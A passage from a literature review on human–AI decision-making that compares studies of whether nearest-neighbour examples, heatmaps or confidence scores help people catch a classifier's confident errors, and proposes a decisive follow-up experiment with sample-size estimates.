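| Display | Switched to a right suggestion | Kept a right answer against a wrong suggestion | Gain in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 41.1% | 88.8% | 7.2 |
| Heatmap | 33.1% | 83.7% | 4.1 |
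| Neighbours | 49.0% | 79.3% | 7.3 |
| Neighbours with heatmaps | 50.4% | 72.7% | 5.5 |

People who saw neighbours followed right suggestions more often than people who saw only the suggestion, but they also gave up more right answers. Only the difference in right answers given up was statistically established, and only when Casolin and colleagues combined the two groups that saw neighbours. Accuracy improved by almost the same amount with neighbours as without.

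The choice of examples made the wrong suggestions convincing. For four of the five wrong suggestions, both neighbours belonged to the species the classifier had wrongly suggested. The display also omitted the neighbours' labels and the classifier's predictions for them, so participants could not see the classifier's past mistakes, which had helped Chen and colleagues' participants.

In a second task, participants had to guess the classifier's suggestion from the explanation alone. When the suggestion was wrong and both neighbours matched it, people shown neighbours were 33.6 points more accurate than people shown heatmaps. They could work out what the classifier would suggest, but this did not help them recognise that the suggestion was wrong.

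Other studies disagree about whether examples help people spot wrong advice. According to Casolin and colleagues, Humer and colleagues found that examples helped when the advice was about images, while Wang and Yin found no such benefit. Morrison and colleagues found that bird experts were more easily misled than novices when the examples matched a wrong recommendation.

Explanations can also make people surer without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants decided first alone, then with a prediction, and then with an explanation. Their average confidence rose from 3.61 with the prediction to 3.81 with the explanation, but their accuracy did not improve. The result pools different explanations, so it does not measure the effect of neighbours alone.

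### Class probabilities or similar images

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) compared the two kinds of information directly. They recruited 302 raters from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists, to assign each skin lesion one of seven diagnoses. The raters judged each image first without help and then with one form of support from a neural network. The forms of support included the softmax probability of each diagnosis and a set of similar images with known diagnoses, which the network found by comparing representations.

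The probabilities raised the raters' accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%, but the similar images did not improve it. Raters spent an average of 16.5 seconds per case with similar images and 4.6 seconds with probabilities. They opened fewer of the images as the study went on.

The comparison favoured the probabilities, which immediately show the network's preferred diagnosis. The image display contained the four nearest examples of each diagnosis, 28 in total. Raters therefore could not count labels to see which diagnosis the neighbours supported, and had to compare the images themselves. Tschandl and colleagues acknowledge that another way of presenting similar images might still help.

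In a later test, 155 raters saw probabilities that the researchers had sometimes altered to favour a random wrong diagnosis. The median rater gained 9.5 points in accuracy with unaltered probabilities and lost 6.3 points with altered ones. Raters at every level of experience were susceptible to the altered probabilities. No group saw probabilities and similar images together, so the study doesn't show whether the images would have reduced the harm.

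### Adding neighbours to confidence

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) is the closest study to the comparison needed here. Its 320 lay participants saw an image, the label predicted by a residual network and the network's softmax confidence, then decided whether the label was correct. Some groups also saw a heatmap, and another group saw the three nearest training images from the predicted class. Half the participants judged ImageNet photographs, and the other half photographs of 120 dog breeds.

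The researchers sampled right and wrong predictions separately at three levels of confidence, so the results show whether seeing the neighbours helps people spot confident errors. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions on ordinary images.

| Softmax confidence | Prediction | ImageNet: confidence only | ImageNet: with neighbours | Dogs: confidence only | Dogs: with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
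| 0.8 or more | right | 92.2 | 96.6 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| 0.8 or more | wrong | 43.2 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 18.8 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | right | 88.8 | 86.8 | 74.1 | 76.9 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | wrong | 59.2 | 55.0 | 32.8 | 24.6 |
| below 0.3 | right | 75.5 | 83.9 | 64.4 | 60.4 |
| below 0.3 | wrong | 78.6 | 88.6 | 67.0 | 56.0 |

On ImageNet, neighbours helped people reject wrong predictions mainly when softmax confidence was below 0.3, where the low score was already a warning. They made almost no difference to how often people caught confident errors. On dogs, people shown neighbours caught fewer errors at every level of confidence. Each group gave only about 100 answers on confident errors, so the 7-point difference on dogs could easily be due to chance.

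Seeing neighbours did help people accept correct confident predictions, most clearly on dogs. Suppose 1,000 confident predictions about dogs include 50 errors. At the rates in the table, people who saw only the confidence would reject 127 correct predictions and 13 wrong ones. People who also saw neighbours would reject 24 correct predictions and 9 wrong ones. They would miss four more errors, but about 27% of their rejections would be justified, compared with 9%. Whether this is better depends on how much worse it is to miss an error than to check a prediction unnecessarily.

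Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen retrieved neighbours only from the predicted class, so participants never saw a close neighbour with another label. A neighbour could be evidence against a prediction only if it looked different from the input. All groups also saw three random training images of the predicted class before every question. The comparison therefore measures what the nearest examples add to confidence scores and random examples together, which may be less than they would add to confidence scores alone.

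*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) also tested adding neighbours to confidence. Its 288 participants decided on loan applications in one of six conditions. One condition showed a random forest's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its overall accuracy. Another added the three nearest training examples. People were more likely to follow the prediction when confidence was high. The main findings include more accurate decisions with counterfactual explanations, which show how an application would have to change to get a different result, but they don't include a similar benefit from neighbours.

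This study is also a weak test of confident errors, because only two of the eight applications were confident errors. With about 48 people in each condition, that gives roughly 96 answers per condition about the same two applications. The display also labelled the neighbours with the classifier's predictions instead of their true labels. If the classifier made the same mistake on all three neighbours, their labels would match its prediction for the application and seem to confirm it.

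Cau and Spano also describe a 2023 experiment on stock trading. When a prediction was wrong but had high confidence, people relied on it more with example-based explanations than with feature-based or rule-based ones.

### Marking the parts that match

A neighbour may mislead people because they see a general resemblance and overlook the detail that matters. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, tried to prevent this by marking matching parts. One of their classifiers, CHM-Corr, reorders the 50 nearest training images by how well five small patches of the input match patches in each image. It then predicts the most common class among the top 20. Participants saw up to five of these images, with boxes around the matching patches.

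About 60 people tested each type of explanation on each of two datasets, ImageNet and a set of photos covering 200 bird species. Every participant saw a predicted label and a confidence score, and decided whether the label was correct. Half the predictions were wrong. The table gives the results for birds.

| Classifier and display | Overall accuracy | Wrong predictions rejected | Right predictions accepted |
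|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network, no examples | 65.5% | 41.2% | 89.9% |
| Nearest-neighbour classifier, plain neighbours | 64.8% | 33.2% | about 96% |
| CHM-Corr, marked neighbours | 69.7% | 53.5% | 86.0% |

People who saw plain neighbours accepted two-thirds of the wrong predictions. In one case, both neighbour-based classifiers mistook a phoebe for an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw plain neighbours accepted the mistake, while all three who saw marked neighbours rejected it. The plain neighbours were less varied, so they gave people less evidence against the prediction. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen also suggest that some boxes made people doubt the classifier by marking irrelevant background.

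These three groups judged different classifiers and images and saw different confidence scores, so the examples were not the only difference between them. The first group saw softmax confidence, while the others saw the share of the 20 selected neighbours that belonged to the predicted class, together with the examples behind that score.

People who saw CHM-Corr's neighbours with the boxes hidden were 65.7% accurate, 4 points below those who saw the boxes. On ImageNet, the boxes made no significant difference, and the group shown no examples was the most accurate, at 81.6%. Most people already know what everyday objects look like, so they may not need help comparing details.

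The study also tested a workflow in which the system accepts confident predictions automatically and people judge only the rest. On ImageNet, this raised accuracy from 86.1% for the residual network alone to 88.6%. But people never see the confident errors, so showing neighbours cannot help catch them.

### An experiment that would settle the question

The table shows which of the necessary conditions each study included.

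| Study | Confidence alone | Neighbours alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasgow and colleagues | no | yes | no |
| Chen and colleagues | no | yes | no |
| Casolin and colleagues | no | yes | no |
| Tschandl and colleagues | yes | yes | no |
| Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen | yes | no | yes |
| Cau and Spano | yes | no | yes |
| Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen | yes, for another classifier | no | yes, but with a neighbour-based confidence |

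A decisive experiment would use one classifier and one set of cases, and assign participants at random to one of five displays:

- the prediction only
- the prediction and its softmax confidence
- the prediction and its neighbours
- the prediction, its confidence and its neighbours
- the prediction, its confidence and a neighbour score as a number

Comparing the second display with the fourth would show whether examples help people spot errors more than confidence alone does. Comparing the fourth with the fifth would show whether people need to see the examples or only the score. The neighbours should come from the whole training set and appear with their true labels and the classifier's predictions for them, because Chen and colleagues' participants did best with this information.

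The experiment would also need enough confident errors. Suppose people catch a share p₁ of them with confidence alone and p₂ with neighbours as well. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent answers needed in each group is about

$$n\approx\frac{7.84\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Detecting a rise from 45% to 55% takes about 390 answers per group, roughly four times as many as Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen had. If each person judges ten confident errors and answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the number needed per group is multiplied by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 740. That is 74 people per group and 370 in total, not many more than in the larger studies above. The errors should also be varied, because a result from two loan applications may not hold for others.

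Before the experiment, someone should check the labels of the apparent errors. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen found that about 63% of the medium-confidence ImageNet images that people misjudged when shown neighbours had debatable labels. The analysis should also separate errors whose neighbours mostly have other labels from errors whose neighbours support the prediction, as happens when the image and its neighbours share a misleading cue. Seeing neighbours might help people with the first group and mislead them with the second, and an average over both could hide this. The experiment should also include correct predictions with the same high confidence, to distinguish people who spot errors from people who reject more predictions overall.

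Researchers could use language models to help choose between displays before recruiting people. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses them as stand-ins for study participants. One of its prompts asks the model to act as a participant and shows it a classifier's prediction about a person in census data, along with two neighbours, their true labels and the classifier's predictions for them. That prompt has no confidence score either, though one would be easy to add. The final comparison would still need human participants, because a language model may not be misled by the same resemblances as a person.

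The error rate could also affect the result. In the studies in the table, about 20% to 67% of predictions were wrong, whereas a deployed classifier might be wrong on only 2% of its confident predictions. People who rarely see an error may stop examining the neighbours, as Tschandl and colleagues' raters began to do within a single study. At a 2% error rate, collecting 740 answers on errors would take 37,000 answers per group. A more practical plan is to run the main comparison with many errors, then run a smaller test of the best display at a realistic error rate.
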